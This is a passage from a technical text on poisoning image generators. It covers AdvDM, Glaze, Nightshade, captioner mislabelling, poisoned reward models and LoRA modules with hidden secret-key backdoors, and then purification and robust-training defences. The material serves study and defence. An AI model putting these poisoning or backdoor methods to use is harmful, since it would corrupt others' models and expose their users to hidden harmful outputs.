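The attacks on classifiers in the previous section used pictures optimized to reproduce a chosen gradient. This is harder with a diffusion model, whose gradient changes with every random draw of noise and timestep, so researchers have mostly optimized perturbations for simpler objectives. Many of these researchers want to protect artists. An artist perturbs pictures before posting them so that anyone who trains on the pictures without permission gets a worse model. This is still data poisoning, and someone with other aims could use the same method.

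### Three objectives for a perturbation

The most direct objective is to raise the generator's own training loss. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, introduced a method of this kind called AdvDM. They look for a small change that makes a picture as improbable as possible under the model. Nobody can compute that probability directly for a diffusion model, so they maximise the loss instead:

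$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z = \mathcal{E}(x+\delta),$$

where the limit $r$ applies to each colour value separately. AdvDM takes signed gradient steps, as projected gradient descent does, but draws new noise and a new timestep in each round, so the perturbation comes to work on average over the draws. However, the switch from probability to loss is only a heuristic. The loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the probability, and raising an upper bound doesn't have to raise the quantity below it. The case for AdvDM therefore rests on its tests.

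The main tests used textual inversion, which imitates an object or style by fitting one new "word" to a few pictures while the generator's parameters stay fixed. Liang and colleagues fitted each word to five pictures, all of them perturbed. They measured the results by FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures that is lower when the sets are more alike. For pictures of aeroplanes, FID was 54 both without an attack and when each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255, but rose to 117 at 4 steps and 186 at 8. Running the attack for more rounds also raised FID, from 123 after ten rounds, which took 1.8 seconds per picture, to 212 after 1,000 rounds, which took almost three minutes. These results show that perturbations can spoil a word fitted to five pictures, but they are weak evidence about poisoning a generator, because the generator's parameters were not trained on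 the pictures.

An attacker can also target the encoder and move a picture's latent towards that of a different picture. In symbols,

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^{a})\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,\, x+\delta) \le p,$$

where $F$ is the part of a generator that extracts features from pictures, $x^a$ is the target picture, and $d$ measures how visible the change is. Glaze (2023) uses this objective to hide an artist's style. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it compares the artist's style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain, and picks one that is neither too similar nor too different. It then makes a version of the picture in that style, which serves as $x^a$. Nightshade, from the same research group, uses a picture of a different thing as the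 target, such as a cat for a photograph of a dog.

The third method accounts for the fact that the victim's parameters change during training, which can weaken a perturbation computed against fixed ones. DreamBooth is a method of fine-tuning a generator on a few pictures of one subject, and Anti-DreamBooth (2023) is meant to disrupt it. It solves a version of the nested problem from the first section, with a surrogate in place of the victim's model:

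$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta_s^*(\delta),\, x+\delta) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_s^*(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta).$$

Anti-DreamBooth approximates the solution by alternating between training the surrogate and changing the pictures to raise the updated surrogate's loss.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID*, report that moving a picture's latent is comparatively stable, because the mapping from picture to latent is fixed and the attacker doesn't have to simulate any training. They found that methods that work through the diffusion loss take more computation and are less stable. Perturbations also tend to work best against the imitation method they were built for. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, found that earlier perturbations transferred poorly between imitation methods, and that combining several loss terms improved transfer.

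### From a perturbed dog to a picture of a cat

Suppose an attacker wants the prompt "dog" to produce cats. The attacker takes an ordinary captioned photograph of a dog, has an openly available generator draw a cat, and perturbs the photograph until its latent resembles that of the cat picture. People still see a dog, and the caption is correct. When a trainer collects the pair, the encoder turns the photograph into a cat-like latent $z$. The denoising network receives this latent instead of the photograph, so it trains on the word "dog" paired with a cat.

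The trainer mixes the latent with noise to get $z_t = a_t z + b_t \epsilon$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the proportions. Any prediction of the noise implies a guess $\hat{z}$ at the clean latent, and the loss on this example works out as

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 = \frac{a_t^2}{b_t^2}\,\lVert z - \hat{z}\rVert^2.$$

If a picture captioned "dog" has been perturbed so that its latent resembles a cat's, a network that guesses a dog-like latent incurs a high loss, and the training step moves its guess for "dog" towards the cat. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in the cross-attention layers, which connect words in the prompt to regions of the picture. After poisoning, the region that responded most to "hat" changed from the shape of a hat to that of a banana, the attacker's target in that test.

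When someone later types "dog", the network starts from pure noise, guided only by the prompt. It denoises toward a cat-like latent, which the decoder turns into a visible cat. This can happen even if no picture that looks like a cat was captioned "dog" in the training set.

This account explains the direction of the change but not why so few pictures are enough. In one of Shan and colleagues' experiments, the training set held about 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept. If an attacker added 50 poisoned ones, a generator that fitted its data exactly would draw the attacker's concept about 2% of the time. In practice, 50 poisoned pictures spoiled 70–80% of the output. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the consistency of the poisoned examples. Clean pictures of dogs differ in pose, setting and caption, so their gradients partly cancel, while an attacker can make all the poisoned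 examples push the model in the same direction. Nightshade therefore uses captions that focus on the concept and target pictures that a generator has drawn from one plain prompt. The explanation is plausible, but Shan and colleagues didn't measure the cancellation directly.

### How many pictures Nightshade needed

Shan and colleagues tested 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) on four generators. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, and the team updated them with 100,000 new pictures (the paper's appendix gives 50,000). Those three date from 2022 or 2023, so the results come from an older generation of models.

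To measure success, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of the poisoned concept and had CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, assign each one to an object or style. An attack succeeded on a picture if CLIP chose anything other than the requested concept, whether the picture showed a different object or a shapeless blur. Clean models scored up to 8% on this measure. In a second test, 185 people rated how well the pictures matched their prompts.

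The simplest attack put captions about dogs on unperturbed pictures of cats. On the model trained from scratch, it succeeded 77% of the time with 500 such pairs and 92% with 1,000, measured with CLIP. The pretrained models needed about 750 pairs for 85%. Nightshade reached 70–80% with 50 pictures and more than 84% with 200. Even the generated pictures that still counted as correct were often incoherent, such as a dog with six legs. With only 25 poisoned pictures in training, participants considered just 40% of these "correct" pictures usable. Glaze's perturbations needed about 800 pictures to work as a poison, no better than wrong captions, so moving the latent isn't enough by itself. The choice of captions and targets accounts for much of Nightshade's advantage.

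In these tests the attacker computed perturbations on a clean copy of the victim's own model. When Shan and colleagues instead used one of the other three generators as the surrogate and planted 200 poisoned pictures, the success rate ranged from 72% to 90%. Stable Diffusion XL was the best surrogate, with a success rate of at least 85% on every other model. More elaborate prompts, such as a dog seen from behind or in the style of Van Gogh, made little difference. After a model had trained on 500 poisoned pictures and then on 200,000 clean ones, the success rate was still 84%.

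Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, have since repeated part of the Nightshade experiment with 100 mislabelled photographs of pets. The model's internal representations of prompts moved most when the prompt contained the poisoned word, less when it was about the related animal, and hardly at all when it was unrelated. This supports the idea that the damage is local, but the photographs weren't perturbed, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of Nightshade's perturbations.

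### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Generators represent related words similarly, so poisoning "dog" also damages "puppy" and "husky". Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept at a time in Stable Diffusion XL and grouped other concepts by their distance from it in the model's text representation.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 poisoned pictures | Success with 300 |
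|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The 5–6% in the last row is no more than a clean model's error rate. Prompts for the nearest concepts fail almost as often as prompts for the target, so a company can't avoid the damage by replacing "dog" with a synonym. The damage can also spread between words that are far apart in the text representation but often go together. When a model trained on 200 poisoned pictures of an art style, prompts that named an artist known for that style, but not the style itself, failed at least 91% of the time.

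Ordinary quality checks can miss this attack. Chen and Zhu point out that standard scores average over thousands of prompts on many subjects, and only a tiny share of them concern any one concept. A model can fail on nearly every prompt about dogs while its average barely changes. In the terms of the first section, the attack is a targeted error that also affects related concepts, and the trainer has to test prompts about the targeted concept or those related to it to find the error.

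### Why many poisoned concepts break the whole model

An attacker who poisons enough concepts degrades the model's output on prompts in general, which is called an availability attack. Shan and colleagues picked concepts at random, added 100 poisoned pictures for each to the training data, and tested the model on 20,000 general prompts. The alignment score in the table measures how well the generated pictures match their prompts.

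| Model | Alignment score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Stable Diffusion XL | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

When 250 concepts were poisoned, the model performed worse than a generator from 2017, and its pictures of unpoisoned subjects, such as a seashell, were visibly damaged. When 500 were poisoned, its output was close to noise.

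These attacks used far more poisoned pictures than the attacks on single concepts. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 pictures. If the update also contained 100,000 clean pictures, a fifth of its data was poisoned, and at 500 concepts the share was a third. Earlier availability attacks on classifiers needed similar shares. More surprisingly, the model trained from scratch broke down to a similar degree when 500 concepts were poisoned, with poisoned pictures making up only about 5% of its data.

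Shan and colleagues suggest that mismatched pictures and captions make it harder to learn how text and pictures correspond in general. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reports that later studies call the collapse "implosion" and also attribute it to conflicting supervision. The parameters that connect words to picture regions serve every concept. If poisoned examples pair "dog" with a cat, "hat" with a banana and hundreds of other words with something unrelated, no setting of the shared parameters can fit all the clean and poisoned examples well. *Awakening the Hydra* adds that the regions linked to different poisoned concepts can overlap, so the changes interfere with one another.

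An attacker who wants to plant many backdoors has to avoid this collapse, because a model that produces noise can't conceal them. *Awakening the Hydra* explores ways to plant many concepts without causing the collapse. The collapse is therefore not a reliable limit on how much an attacker can plant, since it depends partly on how the attacker designs the examples.

### Making the captioner write the wrong label

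A trainer can replace all the original captions with new ones from a captioning model. This stops an attacker who only puts the wrong captions on pictures, but it does little against Nightshade. When Shan and colleagues replaced every caption with one from the captioning model BLIP, the attack's success fell by less than 6%. The captioner uses different features from the generator, so it still captions a perturbed picture of a dog as "dog", and the generator's encoder still produces a cat-like latent.

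Generating new captions also gives attackers a target, the captioning model. They can perturb a photograph of a dog so that the captioner labels it a cat, while the generator's encoder still represents it as a dog. The trainer's own software then creates the mislabelled pair, so the attacker doesn't need to control any text. Wu and colleagues studied this attack, called adversarial mislabelling, in a 2025 paper for the security conference CCS.

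In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) made a captioner produce the caption he wanted in 94–96% of cases by changing 7 of the 577 patches into which it divides a picture, about 1.2% of the area. The same perturbation worked on different pictures, so an attacker wouldn't have to compute a new one each time. Parekh didn't train a generator on the resulting captions. The closest evidence of how they would affect one comes from Shan and colleagues' test with wrong captions, in which 500 to 1,000 pairs per concept were enough to poison the models of 2023.

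Perturbed pictures can also corrupt training on human preferences. Some developers train a reward model to score pictures the way people do, then adjust the generator to get higher scores. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes BadReward, an attack on this stage. The attacker submits pairs of pictures for people to compare. One picture is attractive but has a perturbation that gives it the features of a concept the attacker wants to promote, and the other is plainly worse. People choose the better picture, so every label is correct from a human point of view, as with Nightshade, but the reward model is then likely to associate the hidden concept with a high score.

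### Poisoned modules and protected services

Perturbations in training pictures have to keep working after whatever processing the trainer applies. An attacker who trains the model can avoid that problem. Many people customise image generators with LoRA modules, small files that add a correction to some of a model's layers. A layer with weights $W$ then uses $W + \alpha BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Users share these modules online and often merge several into one.

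Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, built modules that worked as advertised but also contained hidden behaviour. One kind produced propaganda in response to general keywords, and another produced harmful pictures only when the prompt contained a secret key. Attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, including on base models other than the one the module was made for and after users had merged the module more than five times. The modules also passed the checks of two sharing platforms. These results are stronger than those for perturbed pictures because the attacker controls the whole training process and can optimise the module to survive merging. They concern the supply of models and don't show that scraped pictures could have the same effect.

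Companies that sell access to image generators have begun to study perturbations as a defense against competitors who could collect their pictures and train copies of their generators on them. A company could perturb every picture before sending it out, but Wang and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade each took about two minutes per large picture on a professional graphics card. Their alternative, RAPID, fine-tunes the service's decoder so that every picture comes out already perturbed, with no added generation time.

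The older objectives worked poorly when Wang and colleagues built them into a decoder. A perturbation computed for one picture can exploit that picture's weaknesses, but a decoder uses the same parameters for every picture, and it moved their latents much less. RAPID therefore drops the external target and pushes each latent away from where it would otherwise be. They report that it consistently made copies worse in tests on four generators and four datasets. They also found that a bigger shift in the latent doesn't always do more visible damage, so latent distance alone isn't enough to judge any of these methods. The setting favours the defender because a competitor who trains only on the service's output, unlike one who trains on scraped datasets, has no clean pictures to dilute the effect.

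### Evidence from newer generators

Many recent generators replace the older denoising network with a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Others are autoregressive and produce a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Results from Stable Diffusion XL don't automatically apply to either kind. A transformer that denoises latents still has an encoder to attack, though perhaps a different one. An autoregressive model may convert pictures into discrete tokens, in which case a perturbation has to change which tokens a picture is converted into.

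In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues used PixArt, a diffusion transformer, as the service that produced the perturbed pictures, and a different generator, SSD, as the downstream model. The study shows that a transformer-based service can produce such pictures, but not how a transformer responds to training on them.

Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, worked with newer systems, including the diffusion transformer FLUX and editing models from the Gemini and GPT families. They hid faint logos in pictures and asked the editing models to add objects. In one test, the hidden car logo differed from its surroundings by 2 steps in each colour value. When asked to add a car, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the logo on it 45% of the time, compared with 4% when asked to add a bag. Busy backgrounds also reduced the effect sharply.

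In another experiment, they fine-tuned a generator so that its own pictures contained hidden logos, which then appeared in 32.2% of the edited pictures. The attacker here controls the generator, and the editing models don't train on anything, but the result still shows that recent autoregressive models react to details that people can't see. These experiments don't show whether training on perturbed pictures would change such models.

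### From fine-tuning to training from scratch

The claim that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures can corrupt a concept comes largely from experiments that update existing models, and the number needed depends on the size of the update. Shan and colleagues found the word "dog" in about 0.1% of the captions in a dataset of 600 million pictures. At that rate, an update of 100,000 pictures contains about 100 captions with the word, so adding 100 poisoned pictures makes half of the examples poisoned. The model was trained on many more pictures of dogs earlier, but the update doesn't include them.

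Training from scratch mixes the poisoned pictures with all the clean ones in a single run. When Shan and colleagues trained a model this way, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the concept. The larger pretrained models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. If the 2% figure held at that scale, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned pictures per concept, which is a small part of a web-scale dataset but far more than one artist could supply. Nobody knows whether it holds, because the only from-scratch run used a million pictures and took eight days on one graphics card, and training a commercial generator is a much larger project.

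These counts also cover only the pictures that reach the training set. An attacker on the open web has to publish more, since scrapers will miss some and filters will remove others. Shan and colleagues tested several filters on sets of 300 poisoned pictures, allowing each filter to discard 10% of clean data by mistake. Removing pictures with a high loss caught 47% of the poisoned ones and left 159, more than enough for the attack. Comparing pictures with their captions caught 89% of plainly mislabelled pairs but only 47% of those made with Nightshade. Searching for unusual gradients caught less than 32%.

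All of these filters were general-purpose, and a developer who expects a particular attack can build a more effective filter. Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade leave regular patterns that, unlike random noise, follow the content of the picture, and that applying both makes a picture easier to detect. These patterns also help software that removes perturbations. Fine-tuning experiments on randomly chosen web pictures skip filtering, so they can't show how many poisoned pictures would get through a commercial developer's filters.

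*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) gives some idea of what happens at full scale, though it tested a different kind of model. It trained a CLIP-type model from scratch on 400 million captioned pictures, 1,000 of which were poisoned. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, even though the attacker had no control over captions. A very small share of the data can therefore matter even in a large training run. But the goal was to change the label of one picture, which is a much narrower target than everything a generator draws for the word "dog".

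## Experiments in cleaning perturbed pictures and in robust training of image generators

A trainer who expects perturbed pictures can filter them out, purify them, or use robust training. Purification means processing a picture to remove an adversarial perturbation before training on it. Robust training leaves the pictures as they are and changes the training so that perturbed ones do less harm. Researchers have tested purification mostly against the perturbation tools that artists use, and robust training mostly on clean or randomly corrupted data.

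Ignoring a perturbation is risky even if nobody aimed it at the generator, because a diffusion model may copy it. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) perturbed handwritten digits from MNIST to produce 51,918 pictures that a classifier misread. They trained a diffusion model on these pictures with the correct labels and used it to generate new digits. The classifier misread 93.6% of the new digits, compared with 0.5% when the model had been trained on clean pictures. When only part of the training data was perturbed, the classifier's accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the perturbed share. MNIST pictures have only 784 greyscale pixels, so a large text-to-image model may behave differently.

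### Why noise, rescaling and denoising weaken a perturbation

A perturbation works through many tiny changes acting together, so anything that disturbs their arrangement can weaken the perturbation. Suppose an attacker changes four neighbouring pixels by +3, −3, +3 and −3. If the trainer shrinks the picture by averaging the four into one pixel, the changes cancel. A perturbation that shifts a whole patch in one direction survives the averaging but is easier to see.

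Added noise works differently, by moving the picture away from the exact one for which the attacker tuned the perturbation. Because real encoders are not linear, the perturbation's tiny changes may no longer add up in the noisy picture. If the encoder were linear, random noise would blur its output but leave the attacker's shift in place. Noise also spoils the picture, so the trainer needs a way to remove it.

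DiffPure, a 2022 method, uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations from pictures. The trainer adds a moderate amount of noise to a picture and then runs the model's denoising steps. The model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it fills in ordinary detail where the noise has covered the perturbation. More noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the original picture.

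In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found on CIFAR-10 that purification moves a perturbed picture further from the clean one. With a standard diffusion model, the distance to the clean picture grew from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change in any colour value grew from about 3% of the full range to about 32%. A score of visual similarity also fell.

Liu and Wei attribute part of the benefit to compression. When they fixed the random noise inside the purifier, a cloud of slightly different pictures shrank from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. Fresh noise on every run moved the output about 170 times as far as differences between the inputs did. The purifier therefore changes a picture a lot, but the perturbation has little effect on the result. Liu and Wei studied classifiers rather than training, but the same effect would suit a trainer, who needs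 a photograph of a dog to produce a dog-like latent but doesn't need the exact original back.

### A user study of imitation from perturbed art

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues asked whether a forger can imitate an artist when every available picture by that artist carries a perturbation. They tested Glaze and Mist, which target the encoder, and Anti-DreamBooth, which targets the denoising network, each at its strongest setting. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022, on 18 pictures and generated new ones for ten prompts.

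They did this with uncleaned pictures and with four countermeasures. The first two were plain added noise and DiffPure. The third, IMPRESS++, is more complex and needs access to the model's internals. The fourth, noisy upscaling, adds noise and then enlarges the picture with a model. Glaze's developers had already reported that Glaze withstands JPEG compression followed by upscaling. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnifies the marks left by compression but handles random noise well because its training pictures contained some.

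Paid online participants compared each result with a picture from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unperturbed work. Five people judged every pair, and separate studies covered which picture looked better and which captured the style better. The success rate is the share of judgements that favoured the picture made from perturbed work. A rate of 50% means the perturbation made no difference, and a rate near zero means it protected the artist.

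Noisy upscaling reached a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. Plain noise and DiffPure also weakened the protections considerably, while IMPRESS++ had no significant advantage over the simpler methods. A forger can try all four methods and keep the best picture for each prompt. The pictures chosen this way matched or beat imitations made from unperturbed work, but the comparison is biased in the forger's favor because imitation from unperturbed work got only one attempt.

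Glaze did badly even when nobody tried to remove it. Participants preferred 30% of the pictures made from uncleaned Glaze work, compared with at most 10% implied by Glaze's own evaluation. Hönig and colleagues think small differences in the fine-tuning set-up caused the gap. They used a popular public script instead of the one from the Glaze evaluation, and an artist can't control which script a forger uses.

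Noisy upscaling had about the same median results for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). This matters because Glaze's developers had criticised IMPRESS, an earlier purification method, for working poorly on artists whose work was not already well represented in the model's training data. Results varied widely between individual artists, however. Cleaning worked worst for those whose style the model imitated badly even from unperturbed pictures, and artists cannot check in advance whether they are in this group.

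Most artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed the tools' weaknesses, so the judges were mostly laypeople. Laypeople may miss flaws that an artist would notice, but they may also be the people who buy the pictures. The experiments cover fine-tuning on one artist's work and do not include Nightshade, which is meant to corrupt a generator trained on many people's pictures.

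### The Glaze team's reply

The Glaze team repeated the experiment and confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. Their main objection is that it removes the artist's own detail along with the perturbation, because heavy noise makes the upscaler guess large parts of the picture, and a forger needs that detail to learn the style. According to the team, smooth styles with flat colours are the most vulnerable, while faces, textured art and high-contrast art lose much of their quality. The team first used its own version of the upscaler and later acknowledged that the original code gave better pictures.

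The user study partly addresses this objection, because participants judged quality as well as style and still often preferred the cleaned version. But ten artists are too few to establish how well cleaning preserves each kind of art. The Glaze team published example pictures rather than a comparable user study, so its evidence shows that cleaning can fail but not how often.

In response, the team released Glaze 2.1, which it says protects better against noisy upscaling. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a model to clean pictures perturbed with this version and reported promising results.

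The two groups also disagree about whether an imperfect tool is worth having. Hönig and colleagues warn that a false sense of security can lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have withheld. The Glaze team compares its tool to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful even though they aren't guaranteed to stop every future attack. Whether the tool is worth using probably depends on what an artist would do without it. An illustrator who must show a portfolio online to find clients loses little by using it beyond some picture quality, but an artist who publishes only because of the tool takes a real risk.

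Glaze's developers call it "not a permanent solution" on their website and warn that it does little to protect styles that base models can already imitate. Nightshade's developers give a similar warning on their own website, quoted by the business news site The American Genius, that the tool is unlikely to stay effective for long.

### Learning to recognise Nightshade

The general-purpose filters described in the previous section missed about half of Nightshade's pictures or more. A filter built for Nightshade does far better, although Shan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Nightshade avoids detection by automated tools and by people.

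*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) makes use of the wide availability of the protection tools. Anyone who runs a picture through such a tool can compare the two versions and measure exactly what changed. Foerster and colleagues used the tools to make perturbed examples and trained a system on the patterns that the tools leave. The system can detect a perturbation, estimate it and remove it. Because it learns from examples, it doesn't need Glaze's code, which the developers had kept closed to make attacks like this harder.

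LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, about one Nightshade picture in 5,000 would get into the training set. A laboratory test can't rule out false alarms on the open web, but a trainer could tolerate some. If the filter wrongly discarded one clean picture in 100,000, a dataset of 600 million would lose only 6,000.

Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed removes the perturbations effectively and that a single model can recognise perturbations from several tools. Removal matters more to a forger, who needs one artist's pictures and has to clean them, than to the trainer of a large generator, who can discard suspicious pictures. If the artist only wanted to stay out of the dataset, discarding the pictures achieves that.

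The system depends on having examples, so it might fail against new perturbation software that is never released, unless the output resembles a known tool's. This limitation does little for artists, who rely on tools that are easy to obtain. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade together have been downloaded over 8.8 million times. The project shares its own code only with researchers who request it.

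Specialised cleaners may not be necessary. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image-to-image models, which redraw a picture in response to a request, can defeat protective perturbations. It warns that the problem may get worse as these models improve.

### A published picture cannot change

An artist chooses a perturbation once, when the picture goes online. A forger can download the picture and wait to train on it until better cleaning software exists. The artist can upload a new version with stronger protection, but copies of the old one may remain in archives and other people's datasets. Hönig and colleagues therefore argue that a better tool can't protect pictures already published with a broken one, and that artists who perturb their pictures are at a permanent disadvantage. The forger also benefits from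 unprotected pictures that the artist published before using the tool. To defeat the perturbation, the forger needs only one fine-tuning method that works despite it, which may be one developed after the picture was published.

The argument is strongest for artists, who want protection that lasts for years. A saboteur who wants to damage one particular generator needs the perturbation to work only once, and can publish the pictures shortly before the trainer collects data. If a cleaner appears a year later, after the model has trained on the pictures, the trainer has to clean the dataset and train again to benefit from it. Such a delay would seriously harm a company that rarely trains from scratch.

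Cleaning 600 million pictures with a diffusion model also takes a great deal of computation, and if the cleaner alters fine detail in all of them, the generator learns from the altered versions. Using a detector to pick out suspicious pictures avoids most of this computation and alteration, but the trainer then relies on the detector to find the perturbed pictures.

### Adversarial training for image generators

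A trainer can make the encoder more robust to perturbations instead of cleaning each picture. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) developed an encoder and decoder called SRL-VAE, which accurately reconstructed pictures perturbed with Glaze, Mist and PhotoGuard. Stable Diffusion's standard encoder and decoder reconstructed these pictures poorly. The paper also includes a test against Nightshade. This approach strengthens the encoder, which many of these tools target, but the generator has to work with the new encoder's latents.

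Adversarial training of image generators is older than today's diffusion models. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes pictures and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to perturbations. *Rob-GAN* (2019) combined the contest with adversarial perturbations by adding an attacker that perturbed real pictures to fool the discriminator. It reported a more robust discriminator, faster training and a better generator, but the method was not designed to resist planted pictures.

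In *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) perturb the noisy pictures that a diffusion model receives during training. Their reason, too, was unrelated to poisoning. During training the network sees real pictures mixed with noise, but during generation each step starts from the output of the step before, which already contains errors that can build up over many steps. They therefore train the network for the worst distribution of inputs close to the usual one, and prove that this is equivalent to ordinary noise prediction with a suitable perturbation added to the noisy input.

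The correct answer has to change with the perturbation. Adding $\delta$ to the noisy latent $z_t = a_t z + b_t\epsilon$ gives

$$z_t + \delta = a_t z + b_t\left(\epsilon + \frac{\delta}{b_t}\right).$$

The same input could have come from the same clean latent $z$ with slightly different noise. To recover $z$, the network must predict $\epsilon + \delta/b_t$. If it still predicts $\epsilon$, its estimate of the clean latent contains the perturbation, enlarged by a factor of $1/a_t$.

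For a single value with $z = 0.5$, $\epsilon = 1$, $a_t = 0.8$ and $b_t = 0.6$, the noisy value is 1.0, and a perturbation of 0.06 raises it to 1.06. If the network still predicts noise of 1, the implied clean value is $(1.06 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.575$. Predicting 1.1 instead gives the correct value, $(1.06 - 0.66)/0.8 = 0.5$.

*What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (2025) centers on how the goal of adversarial training differs between classifiers and diffusion models. A classifier's output should be invariant, meaning that it stays the same when someone perturbs the input, but a diffusion model's output has to be equivariant, meaning that it changes in step with the input. Training a diffusion model for invariance would pull the generated pictures away from the data.

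This kind of training offers no obvious protection against Nightshade. In the formula, $z$ is the latent of the picture that the trainer received. If an attacker has already made the latent of a dog photograph cat-like, the method teaches the network to return to that cat-like latent from a wider range of noisy inputs. The bound on adversarial training in the section on proofs relied on a search wide enough to include the unperturbed original. Here the search covers errors that arise during generation, and its size does not depend on the size of the attacker's change.

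The amount of computation required has long been an obstacle to adversarial training. If the trainer takes ten gradient steps to find each perturbation, each parameter update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Wang and colleagues use a variant that needs less computation. When a program computes the gradient for the parameters, it can obtain the gradient for the input in the same pass, so one pass can improve both the network and the perturbation. They say that this adds no computation to standard training. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide and on text-to-image generation at 512 pixels, and report that it reduced the mismatch between training and generation. That would be useful even to a trainer with no interest in security, but better pictures from ordinary data are not evidence that the method resists poisoned data.

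### A loss whose gradient levels off

The squared error in the usual diffusion loss gives outliers a great deal of influence, since its gradient grows in proportion to the error. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, replace it with a loss that treats small errors much as before but limits the effect of large ones. For an error $e$ in one entry of the prediction, the loss and its gradient are

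$$H_c(e) = c^2\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{e^2}{c^2}} - 1\right), \qquad H_c'(e) = \frac{e}{\sqrt{1 + e^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is a number that the trainer chooses. When $e$ is much smaller than $c$, the square root in the gradient is close to 1 and the gradient is close to $e$, as with half the squared error. When $e$ is much larger, the root is close to $|e|/c$, so the gradient approaches $c$ or $-c$ and stops growing.

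In the batch of four from the first section, the errors were −1 for the three unaltered examples and +7 for the altered one. With $c = 1$, the first three gradients become −0.71 and the fourth becomes 0.99. Their mean is −0.28, so $w$ still moves in the right direction, whereas with squared error the attacker reversed the step. If training continues, $w$ settles at about 0.65, much closer to the correct value of 1 than the −1 reached with squared error. An attacker who raises the error from 7 to 7,000 gains almost nothing, because the fourth gradient only rises from 0.99 to about 1.

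In a neural network, the gradient for each parameter is the gradient above multiplied by the rate at which the prediction changes with that parameter. The pseudo-Huber loss limits only the first factor, so it doesn't set a strict limit on how much one picture can change the parameters.

Khrapov and colleagues also vary $c$ with the timestep. They use a small $c$ at high noise levels, early in generation, because they consider the model most vulnerable to outliers there. They use a larger $c$ at low noise levels, where the model works on fine detail, which makes the loss behave more like the squared error. Schedules that increased $c$ with the noise level gave the worst results. Varying $c$ adds almost no computation, which is a clear advantage over purifying a whole dataset.

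They tested it by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven small sets of pictures of characters, styles and landscapes. In each set they replaced 15%, 30% or 45% of the pictures with off-topic ones, chosen for being unlike the rest. They measured how much this corruption reduced the generated pictures' similarity to the clean set. With 45% corruption, the scheduled loss did better than squared error on five of the seven sets. On one landscape set, for example, similarity fell by 0.06 with the scheduled loss and by 0.38 with squared error.

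In the other two cases, corruption caused drops of only 0.00 and 0.01 with squared error, but 0.22 and 0.13 with the scheduled loss. Averaged over all seven sets, the drop was about 0.10 with the scheduled loss and 0.20 with squared error. The scheduled loss would therefore be a reasonable choice for a trainer who expects heavy corruption, but seven small sets don't show whether it is a good default.

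### Attackers who know the countermeasure

An adaptive attacker knows which defence the trainer uses and computes the perturbation to get past it. Khrapov and colleagues tested only off-topic pictures, which are not tailored to the defence. They say they left out the strongest published poisoning methods because testing them would look like an attempt to remove artists' protection. They also expect the loss to fail when every picture in a dataset carries an adversarial perturbation, which is the forger's situation in the user study.

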